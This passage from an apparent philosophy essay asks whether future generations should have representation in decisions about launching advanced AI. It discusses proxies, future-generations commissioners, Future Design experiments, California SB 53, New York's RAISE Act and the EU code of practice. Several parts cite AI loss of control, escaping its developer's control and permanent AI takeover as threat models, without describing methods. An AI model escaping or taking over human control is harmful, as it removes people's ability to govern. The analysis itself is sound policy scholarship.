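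Beckman's argument is persuasive for taxes, but it works badly for decisions that nobody can reverse. If AI systems took permanent control, people born afterwards could not repeal the arrangement they lived under, so Beckman's reason for excluding them would no longer apply. Extinction is different because it would leave no laws, rulers or subjects. Someone who bases a right to a say on subjection can therefore grant that right to the descendants of people who lose control of AI, but has no clear reason to grant it to people who would never be born.

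Other theorists appeal to domination. In republican political thought, one person dominates another if she has uncontrolled power to interfere with him, even if she never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Schmidt and Barrett note that some republicans extend this to generations, since earlier people have uncontrolled power to influence the lives of later ones. Tyler John similarly argues that whatever relation makes a ruler answerable to the ruled, whether coercion, domination or subordination, also holds between generations.

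Domination has an advantage over stakes as a basis for future generations' claims when AI decisions change who will be born. Even if a woman born under AI control owed her existence to the system's launch, she would live at the mercy of a system that no human could correct, and the people who set it up would have imposed that on her. She would therefore have a complaint that doesn't depend on comparing her life with never existing.

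Extinction is much harder to describe as domination. Interference changes what a person can choose to do, and someone who never exists has no choices to change. If humanity survives, the woman of 2150 could say that she had been at our mercy, because we might have ended humanity before she was born. But this brings back the actualist's difficulty, since she would have a claim to power only after we had made a decision that let humanity survive.

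### Too many people to govern with

Another objection is that proportional votes for possible people would outnumber the votes of everyone alive, so almost no generation could govern itself. Defenders of a say for the unborn can reply that influence doesn't have to come through votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count a veto as power, and a right to a hearing could also give the unborn institutional influence. Neither grows with the number of people represented, so one proxy could exercise either for 4 billion possible people or for 100 trillion.

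Giving future generations a veto solves the problem of their numbers, but it doesn't necessarily protect the self-government of the living. In the launch case, the unborn gain nothing from an early launch and face more risk, so a proxy who represented them faithfully would always block it. If votes were weighted by stakes, the living could still win if few enough people would come after them, but under an absolute veto they would lose even if there were only one future person.

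A milder power would let a proxy postpone a launch once, for a year, while researchers worked to make the system safer. In Bostrom's example of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait would leave the living almost no worse off, but the lower risk would be worth a great deal to future people if they have stakes. If research made no progress during the year, the delay would leave the living somewhat worse off and bring the unborn almost no benefit.

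A right to a hearing would leave the decision entirely with the living. A government might have to publish its estimate of the risk, listen to an advocate for later generations and answer her objections in writing before it allowed a launch. That could change minds, particularly among people who neglect the long term until someone mentions it, as many participants in the 2019 experiments seemed to. It could also become a formality that officials complete after they have already decided. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want power to grow with stakes, and a hearing gives future people very little power. Someone who thinks possible people have enormous stakes must explain why a hearing is enough.

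### Concern without democracy

Strong concern for future generations can even count against giving equal power to the living. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons start from John Rawls's idea that principles of justice are those people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. They argue that people choosing this way would worry greatly about catastrophes that could destroy humanity's future. They doubt that democracies handle such risks best, because many voters know little about politics, reason badly about it and favor the short term. They conclude that we have some reason not to treat equal votes as a requirement of justice, and to permit experiments with some undemocratic systems.

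Schmidt and Barrett don't claim to know which system would reduce extinction risk most, and they leave open whether other considerations still favor equal votes. The evidence against democracy is mixed. They cite an attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals, which found a strong positive correlation with democracy, and they note the poor environmental records of authoritarian governments. But if a council of experts turned out to be better at preventing extinction, concern for the unborn would favor the council. It could protect unborn people's interests even though they and nearly everyone alive would have no power over it.

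Fritsch argues that democracy already commits people to letting others govern after them. A majority must hold fair elections because the minority may become the majority next time, and a party that rigs elections tries to deny the next group its turn. Taking turns suits things that we received from others, use for a limited time, and can neither divide nor use up, such as a family's shared bicycle. He thinks democratic institutions are like this, so each generation should pass them on in working order.

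On this view, the woman of 2150 has no vote in the 2020s, but we should not take away her turn to govern. Permanently losing control to AI would plainly take it away, because people would still be born but would have no offices to fill. The argument applies less neatly to extinction, which leaves nobody waiting for a turn. Fritsch's democrats could still say that a generation which willingly risks being the last has stopped accepting that others will rule after it, even if it wrongs no one in particular. In both cases, it is up to the living to honour the commitment to let others rule after them.

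### Which views fit together

Whether future people are owed a say depends on both whether anyone can lose by never existing and what principle should decide who has power. Frick's claim about the value of humanity is compatible with either answer to the first question.

| Can never existing be worse for a person? | Who should have power? | Say for people who would never live if humanity died out | Say for people who would live under AI control |
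|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Everyone, in proportion to their stakes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Those whom the decision binds or dominates | No | Yes, if they could not undo it |
| No | Everyone, in proportion to their stakes | No | Only if they would be born either way |
| No | Those whom the decision binds or dominates | No | Yes, if they could not undo it |

Every view in the table is compatible with concern about extinction beyond the deaths it would cause. Someone who answers no can base that concern on humanity's final value or on what its future means to the living. Someone who answers yes can also count the losses of the unborn, and on the second row's view can do so without giving them any power over the decision.

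Other combinations don't work if power should follow stakes. If nobody can lose by never existing, a proxy who votes against extinction for the never-born has no stake to represent, although she could still check the bias of the living. If possible people do have stakes, we can't exclude them just because they can't take part, unless we are also willing to leave babies unrepresented. In that case we also can't promise the living the final word, because the unborn will usually have far more at stake in total when the two groups disagree.

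## Who could speak for people who do not yet exist?

A proxy for people who don't exist yet could not ask them what they want, and they could not appoint or dismiss her. The member of parliament for a fishing port, by contrast, can ask the fishermen who elected her what they want from a new harbour, and they can vote her out if she sides with the shipping companies instead.

Someone who speaks for future people would need to know enough about their interests to argue for them. She would also need authorisation from someone entitled to give her the role, and accountability to someone who can make her answer for doing it badly. Finally, she would need independence from people who gain when she fails.

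### Nobody to contradict her

Knowledge is probably the easiest of these to get. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, points out that a proxy has to forecast what the world will be like, work out what people in it will need, and then weigh those needs against ours. Forecasting is getting harder. MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*, cites an estimate that modern humans have existed for about 800 lifetimes and that the last two brought more scientific and technological change than all the others combined. Future people will also disagree about taxes and climate policy, as we do. But a proxy can be confident that they will need clean water, and knowing basic needs like that is enough for many decisions.

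Future generations cannot authorise representatives or hold them to account. Iñigo González-Ricoy, a political philosopher, explains in Philosophy News why representation normally requires both. When a parliament acts, we treat the act as belonging to the voters, which makes sense only if they authorised their representatives and can hold them to account.

Setälä distinguishes two faults that this allows. Misrepresentation occurs when someone gets future people's interests wrong through ignorance, bias or calculation. Negligence occurs when nobody gives those interests proper weight, even if everyone knows what they are. Fishermen can correct a politician who misrepresents them, but future generations can't correct one who claims they will thank us for restoring the empire. The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that proxies would use the unborn in this way to promote their own agendas.

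Independence is difficult for a proxy because she is alive now, and so is everyone who could appoint her, pay her or abolish her post. In the launch case, she would gain 14.4 expected years from launching, as would the people she was supposed to restrain. Fritsch's argument that nobody should judge their own cause seems to call for an official with nothing to gain, but no such person exists in this case. A proxy could still be independent in the way a defence lawyer is, because she has a duty to argue one side and a reputation that depends on arguing it well.

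González-Ricoy describes three accounts of representation that don't rely on elections. Someone can represent others because her audience, such as a court, accepts her in that role, because she shares their interests, or because she has the expertise and independence to act as they would. Proposals for proxies draw on these accounts in different ways.

### The electorate as trustee

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that when people can't represent themselves, their share of power should go to whichever trustee is most likely to correctly account for their interests. For future generations, they choose the electorate as a whole. Arrhenius objects in Bowman's collection that they don't explain why the electorate would be a suitable trustee.

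They argue briefly that only people who have no children and are too old to have any can be assumed to have no genetic interest in future generations. Designing institutions on the assumption that these people have no moral interest either would be insulting, they add, and might make the assumption come true. This makes it plausible that most voters care about later generations to some extent, but it doesn't show whether they care enough to make large sacrifices for them.

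It also matters whether living people would use the extra votes on behalf of future people or for themselves. Suppose that 100 trillion people would follow us and that we divided their votes equally among the 8 billion living, making each living person a trustee for 12,500 future people. In the launch case, launching would give each trustee 14.4 expected years and take a total of 90,000 years from the people she represents, so a faithful trustee would vote for delay. But if all the trustees voted in their own interest, the launch would win by the same proportion as if future people had no votes, because everyone's voting weight would have risen by the same factor.

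Voters protect future people only if they set aside their own interests, and a secret ballot makes it impossible to check whether they did. Experiments by Schubert and colleagues are discouraging, since only a minority of the public found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject giving parents extra votes on behalf of their children. They accept that parents are good judges of a child's short-term interests, but doubt that parents know better than anyone else what will serve the child's long-term political interests. If they are right, having children doesn't qualify someone to speak for the people of 2150.

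### Heavier votes for the young

A 20-year-old will share more of the future with the unborn than an 80-year-old will. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People’s Voting Power?*, defends giving the young heavier votes, though on their own behalf and not as proxies. (This is the same Angell who, with Huseby, defended weighting votes by stakes.)

Angell's argument starts from the idea that a modern state's policies are so intertwined that they affect everyone living under them about equally. But some voters will die before the next election. Parliaments also make decisions that their successors find hard to undo, such as Britain's departure from the European Union, so an election affects people long after the term ends. A voter's stake therefore depends on how long she will live with the results, and her vote should count for less as she ages. Angell would also lower the voting age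 to about 15 and give the new voters more weight than anyone else.

Unequal votes are less exotic than they sound. Gosseries points out in Bowman's collection that in the 2019 European elections, each Maltese member of the European Parliament represented about 80,000 people and each German member more than 850,000. He still has several objections to weighting votes by age:

- Women and members of advantaged racial groups tend to live longer, so the same reasoning would weight votes by sex and skin colour.
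- Many old people already feel excluded from society, and lighter votes could damage their self-respect.
- People's views may change as they age. If today's young will want what today's old want, the old may be the better guide to what the young will want later.

Angell answers the self-respect objection by noting that the present system may harm the self-respect of the young, who have no more power than the old even though political decisions affect them for much longer. The harm to the old might also disappear if people understood that having a vote that counts for less doesn't make them moral inferiors. The objection about changing views looks harder to answer, at least on matters such as pensions, where people want different things at 25 and at 65.

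Even if Angell is right, the young may not be good proxies for the unborn, and in the launch case they aren't. The table shows what launching would do for people of different ages, assuming it adds 20 years to every living person's life if humanity survives.

| Years left without a launch | Expected years if we launch | Expected years if we delay | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 | 59.4 | 12.6 for launch |
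| 40 | 54 | 39.6 | 14.4 for launch |
| 10 | 27 | 9.9 | 17.1 for launch |

Everyone alive does better by launching, since only someone with more than 200 years left would prefer to delay. The old also have the most at stake, so a vote weighted by actual stakes would favor them, whereas Angell's rule would favor the young because it uses remaining years as a stand-in for stakes. Angell treats the link between age and stakes only as a presumption, and would accept a better measure where one exists.

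If living people gained nothing from a launch, the rule would work well. Someone with 60 years left to live would then lose 5.4 expected years from a launch, and someone with 10 years left would lose 0.9.

Young people's interests are closer than older people's to those of the unborn on how long to wait before launching advanced AI. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year, people with 60 years left do best to wait nearly 13 years, when the risk would still be about 13%. If further delay kept reducing the risk, the unborn would benefit from waiting much longer, so an electorate made up entirely of the young would only partly represent them.

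### Reserved seats

Arrhenius credits Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren (1983) with the first proposal in democratic theory that proxies should represent future people. The most direct way to give such proxies power is to reserve seats for them in a legislature.

They would then have votes, but too few to rule. If 10 of 100 seats belonged to proxies who all opposed a launch, the launch would still pass unless at least 40 of the other 90 members also opposed it, since a tie would defeat it. Like the cap on the weight given to the unborn, this lets the proxies decide the matter only when the living are divided.

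The difficulty is choosing the proxies. If ordinary voters elect them, the candidates have to please the living. If the government appoints them, it can choose people who will agree with it. In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested a stand-in electorate drawn from the environmental movement, whose members already care about the distant future. These voters could dismiss the proxies, but the proxies would then answer to a movement with commitments that later generations may not share.

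It is even less clear who would form the stand-in electorate for a decision about AI. Campaigners for AI safety could argue that they belong in it because they worry about extinction. AI companies could reply that future people have the most to gain from the technology. Both would be making what Setälä, following the political theorist Michael Saward, calls a representative claim, a public statement of what some group's interests are. Setälä thinks people can test such claims in public debate, but that the test is weaker than usual when the group cannot take part.

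### Commissioners in Israel, Hungary and Wales

An independent official could avoid elections altogether. Several countries have tried this, and the three best-known offices had very different powers.

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law creating the office | 2001 | 2007 | 2015 |
| First holder | Shlomo Shoham, 2001–2006 | Sándor Fülöp, 2008–2012 | Sophie Howe, 2016–2023 |
| Main powers | Reviewing bills in twelve policy areas, obtaining information from ministries, advising parliamentary committees | Investigating complaints, commenting on bills, acting against environmental damage | Advising public bodies, reviewing their work, publishing recommendations |
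| What happened | No successor after 2006, abolished in 2010 | Reduced to a deputy's post in 2012 | Still exists |

Israel's commissioner, a retired judge named Shoham, worked inside the parliament, the Knesset. He had no veto, but committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. When the government was in a hurry, as it usually was over the annual budget, a request for more time could come close to blocking a bill. Some members resented his interference in their work, and some complained about the cost. When his term ended, the Knesset didn't replace him.

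Hungary's parliament made its commissioner an ombudsman, an official who handles complaints against public authorities. Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, could tell polluters to stop and call for the suspension of official decisions that threatened serious damage. A new constitution, which the governing party passed with its two-thirds majority, took effect in January 2012. Parliament then put the work of the specialist ombudsmen under a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The advocate for future generations became one of the deputies, who could propose an investigation but not open one alone. Fülöp resigned the same year. The government called the change a simplification, while its critics saw it as part of a wider weakening of the checks on its power. The new constitution obliges everyone to preserve natural resources for future generations.

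The Welsh commissioner serves a seven-year term and can't block decisions. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, but they may refuse if they have a good reason and publish it. In the best-known case, Howe opposed a new section of the M4 motorway. A planning inspector recommended building it, but in June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the plan because of its cost and said that he gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector had. It is hard to say how much Howe influenced him, since he also had financial reasons to refuse. The Welsh law is hard for ordinary people to enforce in court. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to hear a case that used the law to challenge a school closure, because the law's duties were too general to enforce in that way.

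Only the office least able to cause politicians trouble survived intact. Three cases are too few to prove that parliaments tolerate only weak advocates for the future, and Hungary's reform affected other ombudsmen as well. But in each country, living people created the office and could abolish it. Constitutional protection would make that harder, though Hungary's politicians wrote a new constitution. It would also make it harder for living people, the only ones who can remove a commissioner, to remove a bad one.

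Others want to extend the model to international bodies. Lawrence and Reder (2025), in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*, argue that the all-affected principle belongs to most, if not all, theories of democracy and can justify proxies for future people in international law. González-Ricoy mentions two steps in this direction, a European commissioner for intergenerational fairness and a proposal for a special envoy at the United Nations. An international official might be safer from any single parliament but would depend on the governments that appointed her.

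### Citizens who speak as future people

Ordinary citizens can also act as temporary proxies for future people. They seldom take a long view in everyday decisions, but Smith's *Can Democracy Safeguard the Future?* (2021) argues that how people think about future generations depends heavily on the setting, and that organised discussion is a very different setting from daily life. MacKenzie similarly argues that democracy can change people's preferences through discussion as well as record them.

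Researchers in Japan have tested a version of this called Future Design. In *Negotiating with the Future*, Kamijo and colleagues (2017) divided participants into groups of three, each representing one generation. A group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group, so groups that thought only of themselves would leave less and less to later groups.

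Without a proxy, 28% of groups chose the smaller sum. When one of the three members in each group had the task of speaking for future generations, 60% did. That member presumably had to persuade at least one of the others.

Setälä expects inclusive discussion to correct misrepresentation but doubts that it does as much against negligence, which is a failure of motivation. The Japanese result bears on motivation because the participants knew exactly what the next group would lose, so there was little to misrepresent. Giving someone the role of a future person seems to have changed what the group was willing to do. But the sacrifice was only 300 yen each, so we can't infer that a similar exercise would persuade people to give up 14.4 expected years of life.

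Later studies varied the method:

- Shibly Shahrier, Koji Kotani and Tatsuyoshi Saijo had people decide alone. Each first imagined belonging to the next generation and said what it would want, and then chose in their own role. This helped most where earlier players had already done a lot of damage.
- In Nepal, Raja Timilsina, Kotani and colleagues made each group explain its choice to the next one and offer it advice. Groups that had to do this chose the sustainable option more often.
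- In the Japanese town of Yahaba, residents used the method to discuss real policies. Some spoke as people living in 2060 and then negotiated with others who spoke for the present.

The Nepalese version comes closest to providing the missing accountability, because people had to justify themselves to those who would bear the consequences. Outside a laboratory, our successors can't answer what we write to them. Most of this work also comes from one circle of researchers, and replications by others would make the findings more convincing.

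Citizens chosen by lot would have some advantages over a commissioner. No government could pick them for their opinions, and they would return to ordinary life afterwards, with no post to protect. But they would be living people who might want the 20 extra years.

### What a proxy would say about extinction

A commissioner for water policy can speak for the people of 2150 without doing any philosophy, because whoever they are, they will need clean water. She can't start from their needs when the question is whether anyone will be alive then. She has to know whether never existing would be a loss to the people who would otherwise have lived, and she can't learn that from a survey or forecast.

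Suppose a government appoints a proxy for the launch case and gives her accurate figures for every risk. If she thinks people with good lives would lose by never existing, she will oppose the launch. If she thinks nobody can lose this way, she will have nothing to say on behalf of people who would never live, although she could still speak for children already born. If she thinks only bad lives give future people a claim, she might favor the launch. So her advice depends on her answer to the existential question as well as on the facts.

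Mandates written for other purposes don't settle what a representative of future people should say about extinction. Under the Welsh law, public bodies must meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own. Read literally, this duty gives no reason to oppose extinction, since people who never exist have no needs to meet. Legislators surely didn't intend that reading. They assumed there would be future generations, as almost everyone does when making ordinary policy.

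The Future Design method also assumes that future people will exist. In the laboratory, the next group existed whatever the previous group chose, and the choice affected only its payment. In Yahaba, residents imagined living in 2060. Someone who imagines being alive and reasonably happy will probably be glad that humanity survived, but the exercise already assumes that it did. Nobody can play a person who never lives, because such a person has no point of view. The role-play therefore can't show whether the people it represents would lose anything by never existing.

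Someone must therefore write the answer into the proxy's brief before she starts, and only living people can do that. If the government leaves the answer to her judgement, it will in effect decide it by choosing whom to appoint. A government that wanted to launch could find a distinguished philosopher who sincerely agrees with Narveson, and a government that wanted to delay could find one who sincerely agrees with Roberts. Neither would need to pressure the person it chose.

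The proxy could instead weigh each answer by how likely she thinks it is to be true. If she gives a 10% chance to the view that people lose by never existing, each possible person's expected stake in delay falls to a tenth. As with a moderate discount, 100 trillion future people would still easily outweigh the living. This method treats uncertainty fairly, but it nearly settles the question in favor of the unborn, and people who are confident that nobody can lose by never existing will not accept it.

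A proxy with a more modest brief could avoid taking sides. Before any launch, the government would have to state what it had assumed about people who might never live, and the proxy would question that assumption in public. She could ask why the government counted the lives of children born next year but not their grandchildren's, or why it ignored possible people when estimating the risks but mentioned them when describing the benefits. She wouldn't need authorisation from the unborn, since she would be asking on behalf of living voters, who could judge the answers and dismiss the government.

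## Does anyone speak for future generations when AI risks are decided today?

People now decide whether to train a particular AI model, use it inside a company or release it to customers, and developers make most of these decisions themselves. No government has yet faced a decision as stark as the launch case. Lawmakers and regulators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to tell developers which harms to look for first. The wording of these rules matters for future people because a developer has little reason to study a harm that the rules leave out.

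### Rules that count deaths

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's online copy of the law, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

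New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, now uses the same definition. The original version used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's bill also started higher, at more than 100 people, as a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft shows. Legislators in both states later lowered the threshold, which brings smaller disasters under the law but makes no difference to extinction.

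Some people who aren't born yet could count towards the 50, because the definition doesn't require victims to be alive when the developer trains the model. If a model helped someone scatter radioactive material, and sixty people born decades later fell seriously ill, they would resemble the victims of Parfit's lazy technician, and a court might well count them. But if humanity died out, the woman of 2150 would never be born, so she would be neither dead nor injured. The California legislature's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not extinction or later generations.

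The table compares two models, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and assumes that 100 billion people would be born if humanity survived.

| | Disaster that kills 60 people | Disaster that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.06 | 8.3 million |
| Expected number of future people who never live | About none | 100 million |
| Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Yes | Yes |

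Both models fall into the same legal category, although one disaster would kill about 138 million times as many people as the other. So even counting only people alive today, the threshold doesn't distinguish extinction from a bad industrial accident. Defenders could reply that the threshold marks when a developer has to start paying attention and was never meant to rank disasters. They could add that a developer who prevents every AI disaster with more than 50 victims would also prevent extinction.

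This is a fair defence of a low threshold. The problem comes when the developer has to decide how small a risk is acceptable. A one in 10,000 chance of killing 60 people is 0.006 expected deaths, which many industries would accept. The same chance of killing everyone is 830,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. SB 53 lets developers treat these risks differently, since they may set several tiers of risk, and the legislature hoped they would take care in proportion to the scale of the danger. But each developer decides whether to create a tier for extinction.

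Developers have set higher thresholds in their own rules, but extinction would still far exceed them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The California threshold may also stay where it is for some time. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the law's definitions of which models and developers it applies to, but the requirement doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, none of whom has the job of speaking for later generations.

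### Rules that describe the danger

The European Union took a different approach. Its AI Act puts extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted, has no minimum number of deaths. Signatories must always examine four dangers:

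- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The European code serves people who would live under AI control better than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does. If an AI system gradually took over a country's institutions without injuring anyone or destroying property, the takeover might never count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, although it is hard to imagine a takeover that cost nobody $1 billion. The European code requires developers to look for loss of control whether or not anybody dies.

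The drafters also listed features that help show whether a risk is serious enough to count as systemic. One is that the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse, which is true of extinction and a permanent loss of control more than of almost anything else. A developer could therefore give weight to what later people stand to lose without deciding whether merely possible people have stakes. The drafters also name "risks to society as a whole", which someone who shares Frick's view of humanity's value could read as including the risk of human extinction.

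Even so, the chapter's recitals, commitments and appendices mention neither extinction nor future generations. They do mention non-human welfare, so the drafters were willing to consider more than living humans. Signatories must estimate the severity of each risk, but they may use words such as "moderate" or "critical", and a developer could honestly call both disasters in the table "critical".

### Documents that mention later people

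In September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations, in which they promised to use new technologies well and reduce the risks through better governance. It describes future generations as those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet, so, like the Welsh law, it assumes that somebody will be there to inherit it. Governments agreed to review their progress in the General Assembly session that starts in September 2028. If Irving's two to ten years are right, that review will come only just in time to be useful.

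Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, has a more direct role in actual decisions. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and were to choose a growing share of its board. They are there to protect the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. That wording doesn't settle whether future people count if they are never born, so the trustees would have to decide that themselves.

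The trustees don't profit from a launch as shareholders would, but like any other living proxy, they would gain extra years of life in the launch case. Their main power is over who sits on the board, and they have no direct vote on whether to train or release a model. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Living people can therefore abolish the trust, as they abolished the commissioner's office in Israel.

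### Approving a training run

Suppose a company wants to train a model using 10²⁷ calculations, ten times the Californian threshold. It plans to use the model to speed up its own research before selling it.

In California, the company doesn't need permission to start training. SB 53 requires it to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it reviews the risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Those decisions come when training is over or well under way. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so an outside proxy couldn't get them through a records request. When the company releases the model, it must publish a report that includes a way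 for people to contact it, so an uninvited proxy could at least write in.

A company that has signed the European code promises to continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. It runs quick tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of computing. It must also describe whether outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and by what process. A company could truthfully answer that none do, but one that wanted to consult a representative of future people could record the representative's advice there.

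She might ask it to suppose that the run adds a one in 1,000 chance of extinction and leads to discoveries that give each living person an extra 0.14 years of life, or about seven weeks. Each has 40 years left, so the risk takes away 0.04 expected years. That leaves a net gain of about 0.10 years each, or 800 million years among 8 billion people. Each future person with an 80-year life loses 0.08 expected years. If more than 10 billion people would come after us and they have stakes, the run does more harm than good. Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires the company to mention future people.

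The proxy could have one of three powers. The estimated losses below assume that about 170,000 people die a day, and that anyone who dies while the company waits misses the extra 0.14 years.

| Power | What the company has to do | Cost to the living |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Publish her view next to its own risk assessment | Some staff time |
| Hearing | Give her 20 working days with the evidence, then answer her in writing before training starts | 0.7 million years of life, or about 45 minutes each |
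| Delaying veto | Wait one year before starting | 8.7 million years of life, or about nine and a half hours each |

These losses are small, and the veto could benefit the living. If researchers used the year to cut the added risk by a tenth, each living person would gain about 35 hours of expected life, more than they lost by waiting. A well-informed electorate of the living should then want what the proxy asks for anyway.

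The result is different if this is the run that produces superintelligence and gives everyone 1,400 years of life, as in Bostrom's models. A year's delay would deprive the living of about 87 billion years of life, but the resulting one-tenth cut in risk would save them only about 1.1 billion. The delay would be worthwhile only if more than about 600 billion people with equally long lives came after us. So the more important the run is, the more years of life a veto would take from the living, and the more the case for it depends on the unborn.

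A veto over one company may also fail to improve safety. If a competitor not subject to a proxy trains a similar model during the year, the risk remains and the cautious company has only lost its lead. A statement or a hearing has this problem much less, and either could take place while the company is still preparing the run.

### Capturing the proxy

Developers could weaken a proxy for future generations by paying her, choosing her or withholding information from her. The European code already has rules against all three for the outside experts who test models. These experts must not depend on the developer financially or managerially. The drafters consider at least 20 working days appropriate for testing most of the risks. The developer may not retaliate against the experts for publishing their findings, and it may normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. Regulators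 could give a proxy the same protections.

These rules would not stop a developer from choosing a proxy because of her beliefs. On Bostrom's early definition, an existential catastrophe includes permanently failing to reach technological maturity, so humanity could suffer one without anybody dying. A proxy who accepts that definition might sincerely tell the developer that future people need the training run to go ahead. The developer could then publish her statement on behalf of future generations alongside its plans.

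A group that wanted to stop AI development altogether could also get its own candidate appointed to represent future generations. She could then object to every training run, citing 100 trillion possible lives each time. With that many lives at stake, even a one in a million risk looks unacceptable, so nobody could tell from her objections which runs are dangerous. One safeguard would be to allow her a single year-long delay per model, and only if she named the safety work to be done in that year. Another would be to make her state how many future people she was counting and whether she thought people who are never born lose anything.

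*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by the charity AlgorithmWatch, argues that a focus on the far future is convenient for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. If AI stays under control, the companies keep making money, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, they can look responsible by funding safety research and escape blame for the harm they do now. This is a strong objection to a proxy for future generations who can only make statements, but a much weaker one to a proxy who can delay a valuable training run for a year.

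### Does the appeal to future people empower a few experts?

The most developed criticism is broader. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the academic study of existential risk. This approach combines the total view, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the belief that it is valuable for humans to develop into something beyond human). On this approach, extinction is tragic mainly because an enormous future never happens, and the people who estimate the size of that future gain considerable authority over everyone else.

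They argue that few people share these beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some consequentialists hold the total view. Of the 760 members of a transhumanist association who answered a 2007 survey, 90% were men. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of the money.

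They also worry about how governments might use the idea. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the threat of nuclear war left the president alone with the power to launch nuclear weapons. If the threat is extinction and trillions of lives could be lost, almost any emergency measure can seem proportionate. They point to Bostrom's discussion of a surveillance system in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones as a possible defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation.

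Their historical examples support a narrower claim than this. People feared terrorism and nuclear war because they and their families might die, and governments took the new powers without needing any argument about future generations. Counting the unborn raises the number of lives at stake, which makes it harder to say when a measure has gone too far. A council of experts with emergency powers and 100 trillion people to protect, for example, would have no obvious point at which to stop.

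One reply is that these scholars explore ideas and decide nothing. Cremer and Kemp answer that the scholars are deliberately gaining influence, and mention that their ideas have appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General and a speech by a British prime minister. But developers are the small group with the most power over decisions about AI. A proxy for future generations who could demand a hearing would make developers answer to someone, and would give humanity an additional representative, even if a poor one.

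People can also care about future generations without accepting the techno-utopian approach. AlgorithmWatch rejects the mathematics of longtermism but accepts that future people matter and that we should leave them a decent world. Frick and Scheffler give reasons to want humanity to continue that don't depend on maximizing the number of people. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, and they mainly object to everything else that the word "existential" has come to cover.

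They therefore want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction separately from how bad it would be. Companies could do the same in their risk assessments without much difficulty. A developer could report the chance of extinction separately from the chance of smaller disasters and take no position on the unborn. Voters, regulators and a proxy could then argue about what the figure means. That would fix the main fault of a 50-death threshold, and nobody would have to answer the existential question first.

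Cremer and Kemp also propose letting ordinary people judge which risks to take. Policies would go through citizens' assemblies and then need wider approval. They think it extremely unlikely that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a techno-utopia. They also argue that voters limit catastrophic risks out of self-interest, since they would be among the dead, and that diverse groups make fewer mistakes than experts.

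Citizens' self-interest protects the unborn only while the two groups' interests align. In the example, it would not lead citizens to refuse the run, because each of them gains 0.10 years on balance. Diversity doesn't help much either. A varied group may estimate the risk more accurately than a panel of specialists, but all its members are alive now, and an accurate estimate doesn't settle whether people who are never born should count.

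Ordinary people may be more cautious than experts, as the surveys on the pace of AI development suggested. Cremer and Kemp add that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching laws. If the public is this cautious about AI, an assembly on AI might protect later generations even if no one in it mentions them.

An assembly of citizens chosen by lot could also hear from the developer and a proxy for later generations, then decide whether to impose a year's delay. The proxy would have to persuade people who don't share her philosophy and whom neither the company nor the campaigners had picked. She would probably do well if the delay shortened their lives by nine and a half hours each, but she might well lose if the model could give them another 20 years.
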